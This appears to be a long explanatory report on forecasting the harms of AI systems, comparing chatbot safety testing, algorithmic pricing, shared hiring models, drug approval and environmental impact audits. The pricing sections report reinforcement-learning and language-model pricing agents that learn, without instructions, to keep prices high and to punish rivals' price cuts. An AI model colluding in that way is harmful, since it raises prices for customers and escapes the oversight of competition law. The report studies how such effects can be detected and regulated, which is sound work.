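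Anthropic tests its Claude models with both single messages and longer conversations. It reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of requests that involved clear risk. In June 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 handled some discussions of suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models. It largely addressed this by changing the system prompt of its own app, so companies that build other products on the same models have to write their own instructions.

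Outside testing by the research organisation Transluce also found that newer models respond much better to users in a clear crisis, though they still sometimes struggle with creative writing and role-play about suicide. Its August 2026 report covered more than 50,000 simulated conversations with 77 versions of models from developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The conversations were long for a test, averaging around 20 messages, but someone who talks to a chatbot every evening would exchange many more.

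Results for teenagers are less encouraging. Common Sense Media (2025), an American child-safety group, found that chatbots' good answers to single messages masked failures over several turns. In October 2026 it judged ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk after the chatbot failed in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026). This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's scores, because a model can improve on its predecessor and still fall short of the group's standards.

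OpenAI has taken a step towards testing across many conversations by running some of its self-harm and violence tests with "safety context", a safeguard that combines warning signs from a user's separate chats. This could help the model recognise a crisis that isn't apparent from any single chat. But someone may grow dependent on ChatGPT without showing such warning signs, by gradually talking to it more and to friends less.

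These tests also score what the model writes, and it is uncertain how well those scores predict the effects on people. Experts disagree about what a good reply is. Clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI in 2025 agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. The company published a sample reply to a user who preferred talking to AI, in which ChatGPT encouraged contact with other people but then asked what made conversations with it feel easier. Platformer, a technology newsletter, objected that the question invited the user to compliment the chatbot and keep talking.

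The four-week trial gives a more direct reason for doubt. A grader would probably approve of more replies from the text version than from either voice version. About 23% of the text version's messages reminded people of the value of human connection, and 47% were empathetic, compared with 29% of the neutral voice's messages. Yet people who used text became more dependent on the chatbot than people who used either voice for the same length of time. Text and voice differ in other ways, so the kind replies may not have caused the dependence, but they evidently didn't prevent it.

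Among heavier users, non-personal conversations were more strongly linked to emotional dependence than open-ended ones. A developer who tested only emotional conversations could therefore overlook people who come to rely on a chatbot for everyday decisions.

A developer could measure dependence itself by giving a new version to one group of volunteers, leaving another group on the old version, and surveying both after three months. If scores varied as much as Fang and colleagues found, a study with about 840 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 points on the dependence scale. That is a tiny number of people for a company with a billion weekly users. The greater obstacle is time. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, or roughly one every ten weeks, so the results would often concern a version it had already replaced. They would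 still help the company design the next version, but they would come too late to inform the decision to launch the version tested.

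## Pricing and hiring systems that cause harm in combination

OpenAI could study dependence on ChatGPT by running a trial with its own users. A company can't do the same when a harm comes from its system in combination with its competitors' systems. Each company can test its own system thoroughly and find nothing wrong. There is also no single surrounding process to examine, as there was in the Dutch benefits office.

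Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road. Each earns €100 a day at competitive prices and €160 if both charge the monopoly price, which maximises their joint profit. A station that undercuts a rival charging the monopoly price earns €220 that day. But if the rival always answers with a three-day price war, in which both earn €100 a day, the undercutter makes €520 over four days instead of €640. Neither station therefore has a reason to cut its price, and drivers pay more, although the owners have never spoken. Economists call this tacit collusion, and it is usually legal because competition law mostly targets explicit agreements.

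### Programs that learned to keep prices high

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether pricing programs could learn to collude by trial and error. They put two programs in a simulated market, gave each a choice of 15 prices, and let them compete for hundreds of thousands of rounds. The programs could not communicate, and nobody instructed them to cooperate.

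The programs used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each one keeps a table that estimates how much profit every price will bring, now and later, in every situation. A situation is the pair of prices from the previous round, so the table has 225 × 15 = 3,375 entries. After each round, the program updates one entry:

new *Q*(*s*, *a*) = (1 − *α*) × old *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *α* × [*π* + *δ* × max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)]

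Here *s* is the situation, *a* the price the program chose and *π* the profit it made. The last term is the highest estimate in the table for the new situation *s*′, multiplied by *δ*, the weight on future profits (0.95). The learning rate *α* determines how far one round can move the estimate. With *α* at 0.15, suppose an entry is 5.0, the program earns a profit of 0.3 and the best entry for the new situation is 5.2. The new estimate is 0.85 × 5.0 + 0.15 × (0.3 + 0.95 × 5.2), or about 5.04. The rule does not include the rival's profit. At first the program picks prices at random, and over time it more often picks the price with the highest estimate.

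Calvano and colleagues measured the result as a profit gain:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A gain of 0% means full competition and 100% means perfect collusion. Two programs reached gains of between 70% and 90%, depending on the learning settings. In the main experiment the gain was 85%, which for the petrol stations would mean €151 a day instead of €100. The gain fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

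To find out what kept prices up, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other program responded by cutting its price too, and in most cases both prices returned to their old level within five to seven rounds. In more than 95% of cases, the cut lost money for the program that made it. When the programs had no memory of past prices, and so could not respond to a cut, most of the extra profit disappeared.

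A provider that tested one of these programs against rivals with fixed prices would see only that it was good at maximising profit, because the high prices depended on the pair of programs. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new partners, the profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%, then rose again as the programs adapted to each other.

### How far the simulations carry over

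At typical settings, the programs needed about 850,000 rounds to settle. A shop that changed its prices every five minutes would take about eight years to run that many. Calvano and colleagues acknowledge the problem but point out that profits start to rise much earlier, and that firms could train their software before using it.

*Artificial Collusion*, a later analysis of Q-learning, finds that for their programs to collude, competitors would have to use the same algorithm with the same settings and start it at the same moment, even though the first alternative pricing rule the researchers tried did better. It argues that so much coordination would itself suggest a cartel agreement. This is a serious objection to the idea that unrelated programs will come to collude. It is less convincing when competitors buy the same product from the same supplier, because they could then have matching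 software without any agreement.

Researchers also disagree about whether the programs collude or just learn badly. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) describes Q-learning firms that get stuck at high prices because they never discover that undercutting would be profitable. ThinkSet, a consultancy's magazine, reports an experiment by Epivent and Lambin in which price wars followed price increases as well as cuts. That is odd if the wars serve to punish undercutting. Customers pay the same either way, but the cause affects how long high prices last. *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (Xu and Zhao, 2024) shows that programs without memory should eventually learn to compete, though this can take an extremely long time if they put a high weight on future profits.

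The objection about learning time is weaker for newer systems, because a large language model has already had its general training when a firm first uses it to set prices. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) summarises experiments by Fish and colleagues in which agents built on these models reached high prices without instructions to collude. But *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) notes that most studies pit identical or nearly identical agents against each other, and finds that high prices are harder to sustain when one agent is less patient than the other. People may also limit the effect by choosing whether to use an algorithm. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) gave participants this choice in an experiment and found only limited evidence that the algorithms encouraged collusion.

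### German petrol stations

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence from a real market. Since 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change to a public database in real time. The government wanted to help drivers find cheap petrol, but the database also lets pricing software track every competitor's prices. The paper uses records from 2016 to 2018, which include the arrival of AI pricing software in 2017.

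The researchers didn't know which stations had bought the pricing software, so they inferred it from how prices behaved. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the researchers, explain the method in a shorter article with the same title. They looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its price in a day, how fast it reacted to competitors, and how strongly it responded to the oil price and to the local weather. A station counted as an adopter if at least two of these four measures changed most sharply within the same four weeks. About 20% of stations did, mostly in the summer of 2017.

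Adopters might have had better managers or faced different local conditions, so the researchers predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. This isolates adoption that headquarters probably encouraged, which should depend less on circumstances at any one station.

| Stations | Change in margin after adoption |
|---|---|
| All adopters, on average | about +15% |
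| Adopters with no local competitor | no increase |
| Markets with two or three stations, some adopt | no increase |
| Markets with two or three stations, all adopt | almost +40% |

Stations without competitors did not see their margins rise, which suggests that the software raised margins elsewhere by weakening competition rather than by predicting demand better. Where all stations had adopted the software, a station was more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow an increase. A station that expects its rivals to match a cut at once gains little by making one, even though drivers might welcome each matching cut.

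In an earlier draft with the same title, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020) found that margins began to rise only about a year after both stations in a two-station market had adopted pricing software, which is consistent with gradual learning. Prices in these markets rose by about 4 cents a litre, or €2 on a 50-litre tank, an increase few drivers would trace to software.

The main weakness is that nobody observed adoption directly. The draft inferred it from three signs instead of four, and estimated that 30% of stations had adopted the software and that margins rose by 9% on average. The estimates therefore depend a good deal on how adoption is inferred, though the contrast between full and partial adoption appeared in both versions. A brand might also have introduced a new pricing policy in 2017, either with the software or instead of it, and these cases would be hard to distinguish with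 this method.

Clark and Ershov say they could not tell whether competing stations used different programs or the same one. Harrington (2024), an economist who studies collusion, notes that German stations widely adopted software from one developer, a2i Systems. The result may therefore reflect a shared supplier more than independent programs learning to coordinate prices. Clark and Ershov also stress that they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any petrol brand or software firm.

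In articles cited by Clark and Ershov, legal scholars warned in 2015, two years before the software spread in Germany, that algorithms could detect undercutting quickly and punish it. But a normal pilot would not have revealed the harm. If a brand had tried the software at one station in each town, margins would not have risen, because the effect appeared only once every local competitor had it. Even a pilot at all the stations in a town would probably have had to run for more than a year to reveal the harm.

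### RealPage and shared data

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. Prosecutors and tenants alleged that the software used confidential data from competing landlords, and that this helped landlords keep rents high.

Shared data can weaken competition even if no pricing program learns how its rivals react. Suppose a landlord is advertising an empty flat for $2,000. Seeing only competitors' advertisements, the landlord might drop the rent to $1,900 in case they are quietly offering discounts. Software with access to the competitors' signed leases could establish that they aren't and recommend keeping the rent at $2,000. This is good advice for every landlord who receives it, but tenants lose the discount.

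In November 2025 RealPage settled with the US Department of Justice, agreeing to stop using competitors' nonpublic information to determine rents, stop training its models on data from active leases, and not use geographic models narrower than a state (Real Estate News, 2025, *RealPage, DOJ reach settlement in antitrust lawsuit*). It also agreed not to conduct market surveys to gather such information, ProPublica reported. A monitor will oversee the company for three years (Reuters, 2025, *Realpage agrees to limit data collecting to settle DOJ rental price fixing case*). RealPage paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing (Rico, 2025, Associated Press). A federal judge in North Carolina approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*).

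Tenants began filing their own class actions in late 2022 against RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and operators. A federal court in Tennessee has approved settlements worth nearly $360 million, according to a filing of 15 October 2026 described in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026). The settlements cover people who rented homes in buildings licensed to use the software between October 2018 and November 2025. The defendants deny the allegations, and the court has not decided who is right, according to the settlement website, *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)* (Angeion Group).

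A group of states argues that the federal settlement doesn't end their own claims against RealPage (Law360, *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*). The District of Columbia's lawsuit was due for a jury trial in March 2027, but the judge has cancelled that date (Law360, *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*). As of late 2026, RealPage has to work under strict limits on data, but these settlements leave open whether its earlier practice was illegal and how much it raised rents.

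The limits would do little about the German problem. Pooling confidential data requires contracts and data transfers, which investigators can find and a court can prohibit. But the programs in Calvano and colleagues' simulations "leave no trace whatever of concerted action", and the German stations' prices were public by law. Clark and Ershov conclude that a firm that adopts pricing software on its own would not break competition law in most countries, even if tacit collusion follows.

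### Ten employers and one model

In hiring, the combined harm falls on particular people. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, study what happens when many employers screen CVs with the same model or with models built from the same parts. They call it a systemic failure when every decision-maker rejects the same person.

Suppose ten employers each reject 30% of applicants at the screening stage, and everyone applies to all ten. If the decisions are independent, an applicant's chance of being rejected by all ten is 0.3^10, or about 6 in a million. If all ten use the same model with the same threshold, they reject the same people, and 30% of applicants get no interviews.

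Independence is an unrealistic baseline because human recruiters often agree, sometimes for good reasons and sometimes because they share a prejudice. The second row of the table assumes that a fifth of applicants look weak to every employer. Each employer independently rejects 80% of those applicants and 17.5% of the rest, so it still rejects 30% overall.

| How the ten employers decide | Each employer rejects | Rejected by all ten, per million |
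|---|---|---|
| Independently | 30% | 6 |
| Independently, but a fifth of applicants look weak to everyone | 30% | about 21,500 |
| Seven share a model, three decide independently | 30% | 8,100 |
| All ten share a model | 30% | 300,000 |

An assessor at any one of these employers would see the same 30% in every row. Bommasani and colleagues propose measuring the harm by dividing the observed rate of systemic failure by the rate expected if decisions were independent. For one shared model, this ratio is about 51,000. The shared model still shuts out about 14 times as many people as the arrangement in the second row, which is a more realistic comparison. The third row shows how much a few independent employers can help.

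Companies do share suppliers. Bommasani and colleagues cite HireVue, a vendor that in 2021 claimed to have 700 client companies, including over 30% of the Fortune 100. But a vendor may customise its model for each client, and employers may combine its scores with other information, so a shared supplier is not enough to show that the last row describes the labour market.

Their experiments tested the milder case in which models share components. On three datasets used in fairness research, models trained on the same data failed the same people more reliably. The effect was generally larger for individuals than for racial groups, so a standard comparison of groups could miss much of it. When models for different tasks were adapted from the same foundation model, a large general-purpose model, the results were mixed and depended considerably on the method of adaptation.

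### When a more accurate ranking makes hiring worse

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that employers who share a model may not hire better candidates than they would by relying on their own staff, even if the model is more accurate than each employer's staff. The exclusion may therefore come without the better hires that might justify some of it.

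In an invented example, two employers choose in random order, each hiring one person from a large pool with one outstanding candidate. An employer's own staff rank the outstanding candidate first 60% of the time, and the two employers' staff make independent mistakes. A shared algorithm ranks the candidate first 65% of the time and second in half of the remaining cases. The table shows an employer's chance of hiring the outstanding candidate.

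| | Competitor uses its own staff | Competitor uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Employer uses its own staff | 42% | 40.5% |
| Employer uses the algorithm | 45.5% | 41.25% |

An employer improves its chances of hiring the outstanding candidate by adopting the algorithm, whatever its competitor does. But when both adopt it, each has a 41.25% chance instead of 42%. If the algorithm ranks that candidate too low, the second employer has to choose from the same flawed list, whereas its own staff would have assessed the candidates afresh.

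The loss here is small, and with a much better algorithm, one that was 80% accurate, both employers would gain from sharing it. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under certain conditions on how rankings go wrong, there is always some level of accuracy above the human one at which sharing does damage, but they do not claim that it does so at every such level. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates how large the loss can get in a related hiring model and concludes that it does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. That is reassuring about the quality of the people hired, but it does not settle what happens to an applicant whom every employer rejects.

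### Who could see the whole market

An employer sees its own applicants and a petrol station sees its own sales, but neither can say before launch which systems its competitors will install next year. A deployer could write "competitors may use the same system" in its assessment, but it could not estimate how likely or harmful that would be.

A provider with many clients can see more than any one of them. A petrol software firm knows which towns have its software at every station, and a recruitment vendor could in principle count the people whom all its clients reject. The vendor would still miss employers who use other vendors, and data protection rules or contracts might prevent it from linking applicants' records. Providers also have little incentive to treat these effects as harms. Clark and Ershov found that the 15% rise in German margins was in line with the profit gains that software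 developers advertised elsewhere, so a provider that measured its product's effect might well record the harm as evidence that the product works.

A competition regulator would first need to know which companies use which pricing software. Clark and Ershov propose a census, which would show whether competitors use the same program. It should include adoption dates, since the German researchers had to guess them. If the regulator also had prices and costs from before and after adoption, it could repeat the German researchers' comparison between towns where all stations had adopted the software and towns where only some had.

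Regulators could also test programs before use. Clark and Ershov suggest running them in simulated markets and flagging any that respond to a price cut with a punishment designed to keep prices high. Judging by the simulations, regulators would need to test each program against the ones it will compete with, for long enough to let them adapt. This would be expensive, and an update to one program could make the result obsolete. Matching a competitor's lower price is also normal competitive behaviour, so a rule against it could hurt customers.

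In 2018, Germany's Monopolies Commission, an independent body that advises the government, considered changing the law if stronger evidence of collusion emerged. Companies might have to prove that their algorithms had not contributed to an infringement, and outside software suppliers might also be liable.

For hiring, a regulator would need to follow the same applicants across employers, which raises privacy problems. It could avoid them by sending invented CVs, a method researchers already use to measure discrimination. If it sent the same 200 CVs to each of the ten employers in the example, it would expect about four to be rejected by all ten under the realistic baseline, and about 60 if the employers shared one model. The regulator would not need access to anyone's software, but it could run the test only after the employers had started using that software.

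## How forecasts of harm have compared with outcomes

Most of the cases so far drew attention because something had gone wrong, so they can't show how often forecasts are right. Measuring that requires checking a whole batch of assessments against outcomes years later, including assessments of projects that turned out fine. Researchers have done this for new medicines and large construction projects, two fields in which the law has required advance assessment for decades.

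### Medicines after approval

Few AI systems are tested as thoroughly as new medicines. Before a medicine goes on sale, its developer usually tests it in the laboratory, then on 20 to 100 healthy volunteers, then on a few hundred patients, and finally on hundreds or thousands.

Downing, Shah and colleagues followed all 222 new medicines that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, and published the results in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2017. The abstract, which katheride, in *Hot Topics*, reprints for a college library, reports that 71 of the medicines (32%) had a safety event by February 2017. The median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years. The researchers counted 123 events in all:

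- 3 withdrawals for safety reasons
- 61 new boxed warnings, the most prominent kind on an American drug label
- 59 safety communications, in which the FDA alerts the public to a risk

The 32% is not an error rate, because withdrawals were very rare and the medicine usually stayed on sale with a stronger warning. The figure also combines harms that nobody had thought of with harms that had shown signs in the trials and later proved more serious.

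The number of harms on record also depends on how hard people look for them. Joseph Ross, one of the researchers, took the safety communications as a sign that the FDA "is doing a good job" of following new drugs, according to MDedge's *Postmarket safety events common in FDA-approved drugs*. A harm that nobody reports or studies would not appear in the record, and this could easily happen with doctors' loss of skill at performing colonoscopies without AI.

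A newer study shows how much the result depends on which safety actions are counted. In *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval*, Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues (2026) found later safety actions for 69% of 52 cancer drugs that had received accelerated approval. But most of these actions were additions to the ordinary warnings on the label, which Downing and colleagues didn't count. Under Downing's definition, the figure would be at most 12 drugs, or 23%.

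Mooghali and colleagues also found that safety actions followed for 12 of the 13 drugs whose required follow-up studies included safety analyses, compared with 24 of the other 39. They suggest that active monitoring finds more harm. That seems likely, but the FDA may also have asked for safety analyses of the drugs it was already worried about.

Downing and colleagues found that the circumstances of a medicine's approval partly predicted whether it would later have safety problems. Safety events were 2.2 times as frequent among medicines with accelerated approval, and 1.9 times as frequent among those approved close to the FDA's deadline for a decision. A regulator can therefore know on the day of approval which products to watch most closely, even if it doesn't know what will go wrong.

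### What a trial can detect

If a side effect occurs in a share *p* of patients, a trial with *n* patients has a 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* chance of including at least one case. The European Medicines Agency's *From laboratory to patients* (2025) gives the example of a side effect that occurs in 1 person in 10,000. A trial would need at least 30,000 participants to have a 95% chance of including at least one case.

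Real trials are much smaller. *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval* (Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues, 2026) counts how many people had received each of 498 new medicines before the EU approved it between 2011 and 2023. The median was 1,787 for ordinary medicines and 333 for "orphan" medicines, which treat rare diseases. The table applies the formula to these numbers.

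| Frequency of the side effect | 333 people | 1,787 people | 30,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 96% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 28% | 83% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | 16% | 95% |

A trial may also record a harm without anyone recognising that the drug caused it. If the side effect is a rare form of liver failure, a single case may be enough to alarm a doctor. But suppose that 1% of patients would have a heart attack within a year anyway, and the drug doubles this to 2%. In a trial with 900 patients on the drug and 900 on a placebo, we would expect 18 heart attacks in the drug group and 9 in the placebo group, and the chance of finding a statistically significant difference would be only about 40%. Most harms of AI systems are like these heart attacks, because debt, loneliness and missed job interviews are also common without AI.

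Harms that take a long time to appear are even harder to forecast. According to MDedge, most of the pivotal trials behind FDA approvals follow patients for six months or less. For medicines meant for long-term use against diseases that aren't life-threatening, a 1994 international guideline recommends treating at least 300 patients for six months and 100 for a year. It includes no explanation of how these numbers were chosen. Bouwman and colleagues confirmed that 83 of 154 ordinary long-term medicines met the six-month figure. Only 14 clearly fell short, and the number was missing from the public reports on the other 57. But even a medicine that meets the guideline can have a harm that first appears in the third year of use, and adding patients to a one-year trial wouldn't reveal it.

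Patients in drug trials differ from the people who later take the medicine. The European Medicines Agency explains that trials exclude people who have other illnesses or are taking other treatments, because these make it hard to tell what caused a symptom. Amsterdam's Smart Check had a similar problem, because it was trained on welfare applications that caseworkers had already picked out.

### Environmental forecasts

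A dam can't be tested in a trial as a drug can. A US law of 1969 instead requires federal agencies to write an environmental impact statement before they go ahead with a major project, and they wrote 10,475 in the following decade. These statements resemble AI assessments more closely than drug trials do, because each is mainly a written judgement about one project in one place.

Paul Culhane's audit of 29 environmental impact statements, in Environment Canada's *Audit and Evaluation in Environmental Assessment and Management* (1987), found 1,105 forecasts. Fewer than a quarter of them contained a number, and only one gave a numerical probability. Culhane's team then tried to find out what had happened in 239 cases.

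| How the forecast compared with the outcome | Cases |
|---|---|
| Close | 65 |
| Right only because the forecast was vague | 64 |
| Right direction, but the effect was larger or smaller | 35 |
| Some effect forecast, but none clearly visible | 18 |
| Inconsistent with what happened | 15 |
| Effect not forecast, or badly understated | 8 |
| Other, such as effects that were obvious or hadn't happened yet | 34 |

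27% of the forecasts were close, and almost as many were vague enough to fit whatever happened. One statement predicted that the schools of St Paul, Minnesota, had "sufficient capacity to handle additional students" from a new housing development. This would have been true whether the development brought no pupils or doubled the local school's enrolment. Culhane defends the forecast as perfectly sensible. It was sensible for that decision, since the city only needed to know whether there was room, but nobody could learn from it how to forecast better.

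Some forecasts failed because conditions changed. The Army Corps of Engineers deepened a channel near Boston so that larger tankers could use it, but the power station that received the large tankers closed at about the same time, and fewer large tankers came than before. In other cases, someone had considered the harm and dismissed it. According to the statement on a housing estate next to a police firing range in Virginia, there was "no possibility that projectiles would overshoot the range", but in April 1983 a few dozen stray bullets hit houses and gardens there. The Corps also flatly denied an effect that the Environmental Protection Agency had correctly predicted. On average, forecasts were least accurate for controversial effects, where people most need to rely on them.

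Most encouragingly, assessors had missed only three effects altogether, and two of those were beneficial. *Dealing with uncertainty in impact assessment*, from EIANZ, a professional body for environmental practitioners in Australia and New Zealand, similarly concludes that assessors rarely overlook an effect completely but often get its size wrong.

This is weaker evidence of foresight than it looks, because Culhane's team found the missed effects by interviewing 120 people who knew the projects, usually a few years after completion. They would remember an obvious effect, such as bullets in the garden, but they might well not know about a slow harm that nobody had measured. The one harmful surprise, toxic material that dredging stirred up in Tacoma's harbour, was discovered only because later studies happened to test the sediment.

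### Forecasts nobody can check

A British audit in the same Environment Canada volume covered 791 predictions about two oil terminals, a steelworks and a reservoir. The auditors could check only 94 of them, or 12%, and vague wording was the least common reason they could not check the rest.

| Result | Predictions |
|---|---|
| The conditions in the forecast never arose | 407 |
| The project's design changed | 184 |
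| Nobody had collected suitable data | 87 |
| The wording was too vague | 19 |
| Checked | 94 |

The first row comes almost entirely from the Flotta oil terminal in Scotland, whose assessors had predicted the effects of oil spills in many conditions that didn't occur. Without Flotta, the auditors could check 23% of the predictions. At the Redcar steelworks, 160 of 220 predictions became useless because the engineers changed the design after the assessment. Monitoring stations near Redcar recorded air pollution, but nobody could separate the steelworks' share from that of other sources.

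The auditors reached a firm verdict on 77 predictions and judged 44 of them accurate. The inaccurate predictions tended to forecast effects that did not occur. Collections of ignored warnings, such as the European Environment Agency's, leave out such false alarms.

Predictions for later British projects did better. Wood, Dipper and Jones (2000) examined 865 predictions from 28 projects, could check 56% of them, and judged 79% of those accurate or nearly accurate. An Australian audit published in 1991, the first to cover a whole country, was much stricter and kept only predictions that were quantified and scientifically testable. Their average accuracy was 44%, with a standard error of 5 points. This figure measures how close the predictions came on average, so it can't be compared directly with the British 79%, which is the share of predictions judged accurate or nearly accurate. In the Australian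 audit, accuracy averaged 33% where the real effect was worse than predicted and 53% for the rest.

British assessors may have improved by 2000, but differences in how these audits scored forecasts probably explain much of the gap between their results. A forecast of 62 decibels gives residents far more information than "noise will increase slightly", but it can fail a strict test while the vaguer forecast passes a lenient one. A regulator that rewarded only accuracy would therefore encourage vague forecasts. EIANZ notes that assessors already tend to leave out their uncertainty, partly to appear confident and avoid challenge.

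### Lists of harms written by language models

For AI, researchers have mostly tested a narrower skill, which is listing the harms a proposed system could cause. The best-known tool is AHA! (short for "Anticipating Harms of AI"), which researchers from Microsoft and Harvard presented in 2023. Its code is not public, so Zhang, Skoric and Sileno (2024), in *Automating Fundamental Right Impact Assessment*, built a similar tool called AFRIA. It works as follows:

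1. The user describes a use of AI, such as screening job applicants, and names some of the people it affects.
2. A language model adds more groups of people.
3. For every group and every type of problem, such as a wrongful rejection, the model writes a short story about someone it happens to.
4. The model summarises the harm in each story. If asked, it also names the rights affected, suggests safeguards, and rates severity and likelihood from low to very high.

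The AFRIA tool listed 4,580 possible harms from five uses of AI. The researchers counted a harm as meaningful if it followed plausibly from what the system did, was actually harmful, and affected the person in the story describing it. They excluded stories that made no sense, which somewhat inflates the score. By this standard, they found AFRIA's results satisfactorily close to AHA!'s. AFRIA did worse on legal questions, and many of the rights it named were wrong or irrelevant.

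This scoring measures plausibility rather than foresight, so a believable harm that never happens counts as much as one that ruins thousands of families. With more than 900 harms listed for each use of AI, almost anything that later went wrong would resemble one of them, just as almost any enrolment figure would have fitted the forecast for St Paul's schools. An assessor needs to know which few to investigate, but AFRIA's likelihood ratings come from the same language model that generated the stories, with no data on how often such harms happen.

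The types of problem in the experiment were also nearly all mistakes, such as false positives, false negatives and repeated errors. They don't cover a doctor who loses the habit of searching for polyps because the software keeps marking them correctly. A user could add a row to the table for harm from correct outputs and see what the model writes in it.

AHA!'s creators interviewed nine specialists, who disagreed about its value. Some thought a long list would help convince managers that a system was dangerous, while others feared that people would rely on the tool instead of thinking for themselves.

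In *AI Mismatches*, Saxena, Jung and colleagues (2025) analysed 774 real cases to find features that made harm more likely. Of these cases, 261 were documented harms and most of the others were ordinary commercial uses. The researchers turned the features into seven charts on which a team can place an idea before building anything, and tried the charts on six case studies. Including ordinary uses was a good decision, because harmful cases alone can't show which features are unusual. But the researchers worked out the risk factors from cases whose outcomes they already knew. A stronger test would be to give assessors the original proposals for 50 old systems, half of which later did harm, and ask them to pick out the harmful half without knowing what happened.

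That test would be hard to run with a language model, because its training data may well include reports of the Dutch childcare scandal and it could appear to predict what had already happened. Researchers would have to use the model to assess systems launched after its training data ends, then wait for the outcomes.

### Auditing AI assessments

Culhane asked how the assessments that organisations actually filed compare with what happened next, and none of these experiments measured that. Published assessments make the comparison possible in principle. Canada's federal government, for instance, requires its departments to publish an assessment of each automated decision system, rating its impact on a four-level scale.

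An auditor would have to extract every forecast, decide what evidence would prove it wrong, and then find that evidence. Amsterdam's public claim that Smart Check treated groups more equally than the existing process can be tested, because the city could count wrongful flags by group. It is hard to think of an observation that would contradict TikTok's "Medium" rating for residual risk. An impact level has the same weakness unless the department also writes down what it expects to happen. The auditor should also ask the people affected about harms that aren't in the document, and interview them more than once, because interviews after a year or two would miss harms that develop slowly.

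### From medicines to AI

Drug regulators have the advantage of mostly knowing which harms to look for. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of liver damage, which doctors know how to recognize and test for, so the open question about a new drug is usually how often it happens. Medicine took more than a century to develop the shared vocabulary and reporting systems that make this possible. Carpenter and colleagues argue that, for the most advanced AI, nobody can yet list all the events we would want to assign probabilities to.

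Their argument is about catastrophes and is less convincing for harms from AI in a benefits office or a video feed, because people had described many of those in advance. But their remedy is useful for both kinds of harm. One team would write detailed scenarios of harm, and a separate group of insurance specialists would estimate the odds and the cost. The people who invented a vivid story then wouldn't also decide how likely it is, whereas in AFRIA one language model does both.

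Finding 30,000 participants is a huge undertaking for a drug company but trivial for the developer of a chatbot with a billion users, so rare harms should be easier to detect in AI systems if the developer measures the right thing. But tracing those harms to their cause is harder than it is with drugs. A patient knows which pill they took and can report a suspected side effect to a national regulator, and the EU's database holds tens of millions of such reports. A Dutch parent with a sudden debt could not have reported the risk score, because they didn't know it existed.

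The biggest difference is that AI systems change often, while a medicine stays much the same after approval. Some medicines do change, and World Pharmaceuticals, a trade publication, points out that a change in how a company produces a biological medicine can create new safety concerns. A drug's first safety event typically took 4.2 years to appear. At the pace of GPT-4o's major updates, about five a year, an AI system would go through about 21 versions in that time. Most of the evidence would concern versions that no longer existed, and the assessment would go out of date as quickly as the forecasts for Redcar did.

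Developers can limit this problem by measuring the same outcomes in the same way for every version, so that evidence accumulates even as the product changes. They also need to repeat the parts of an assessment that an update affects. A new reward signal may invalidate every earlier result, while a cosmetic change such as a new typeface requires no retesting.

Drug regulators' most transferable practice is writing down what they don't know when they approve a medicine. Every new medicine in the EU has a risk management plan, and Bouwman and colleagues found that 82% of the plans they examined required safety work beyond the routine collection of reports, such as further studies. A regulator could similarly have approved polyp-detection software on the condition that, after a year, doctors' performance was measured with the software switched off.

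## Company risk management and frontier safety frameworks

When companies assess the risks of their own AI systems, they often begin with what could happen to the company, whereas drug regulators judge a medicine mainly by what it does to patients. These two starting points can lead honest, competent people to opposite conclusions about the same system.

### Risk to objectives and risk to people

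Many companies organise their risk management around ISO 31000, an international standard that defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". Each organisation chooses its own objectives. A hospital could aim to treat equally ill patients equally, and then look for anything that threatens that aim. But most companies choose objectives such as revenue, punctual delivery and compliance with the law, so harm to an outsider counts only if it eventually affects one of these. ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for managing AI, partly makes up for this by requiring a separate assessment of the consequences for individuals and societies.

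The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, allow a company to handle human rights within its ordinary risk management only if it considers the risks to the people affected as well as the risks to itself. If it can't deal with every harm at once, it should begin with the most severe. Severity depends on how grave the harm is, how many people it affects and whether anyone can put it right. The cost to the company is not a factor. The Principles are not legally binding.

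The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, falls between the two. It covers harm to people, organisations and ecosystems, but it is voluntary, and each organisation decides how much risk to tolerate. Two companies could follow it carefully, identify the same harm to the same people and reach opposite decisions about launching. NIST also wants organisations to document the risks they can't or won't measure, so the silent district in the pavement example would at least be recorded, though the risk would not be quantified.

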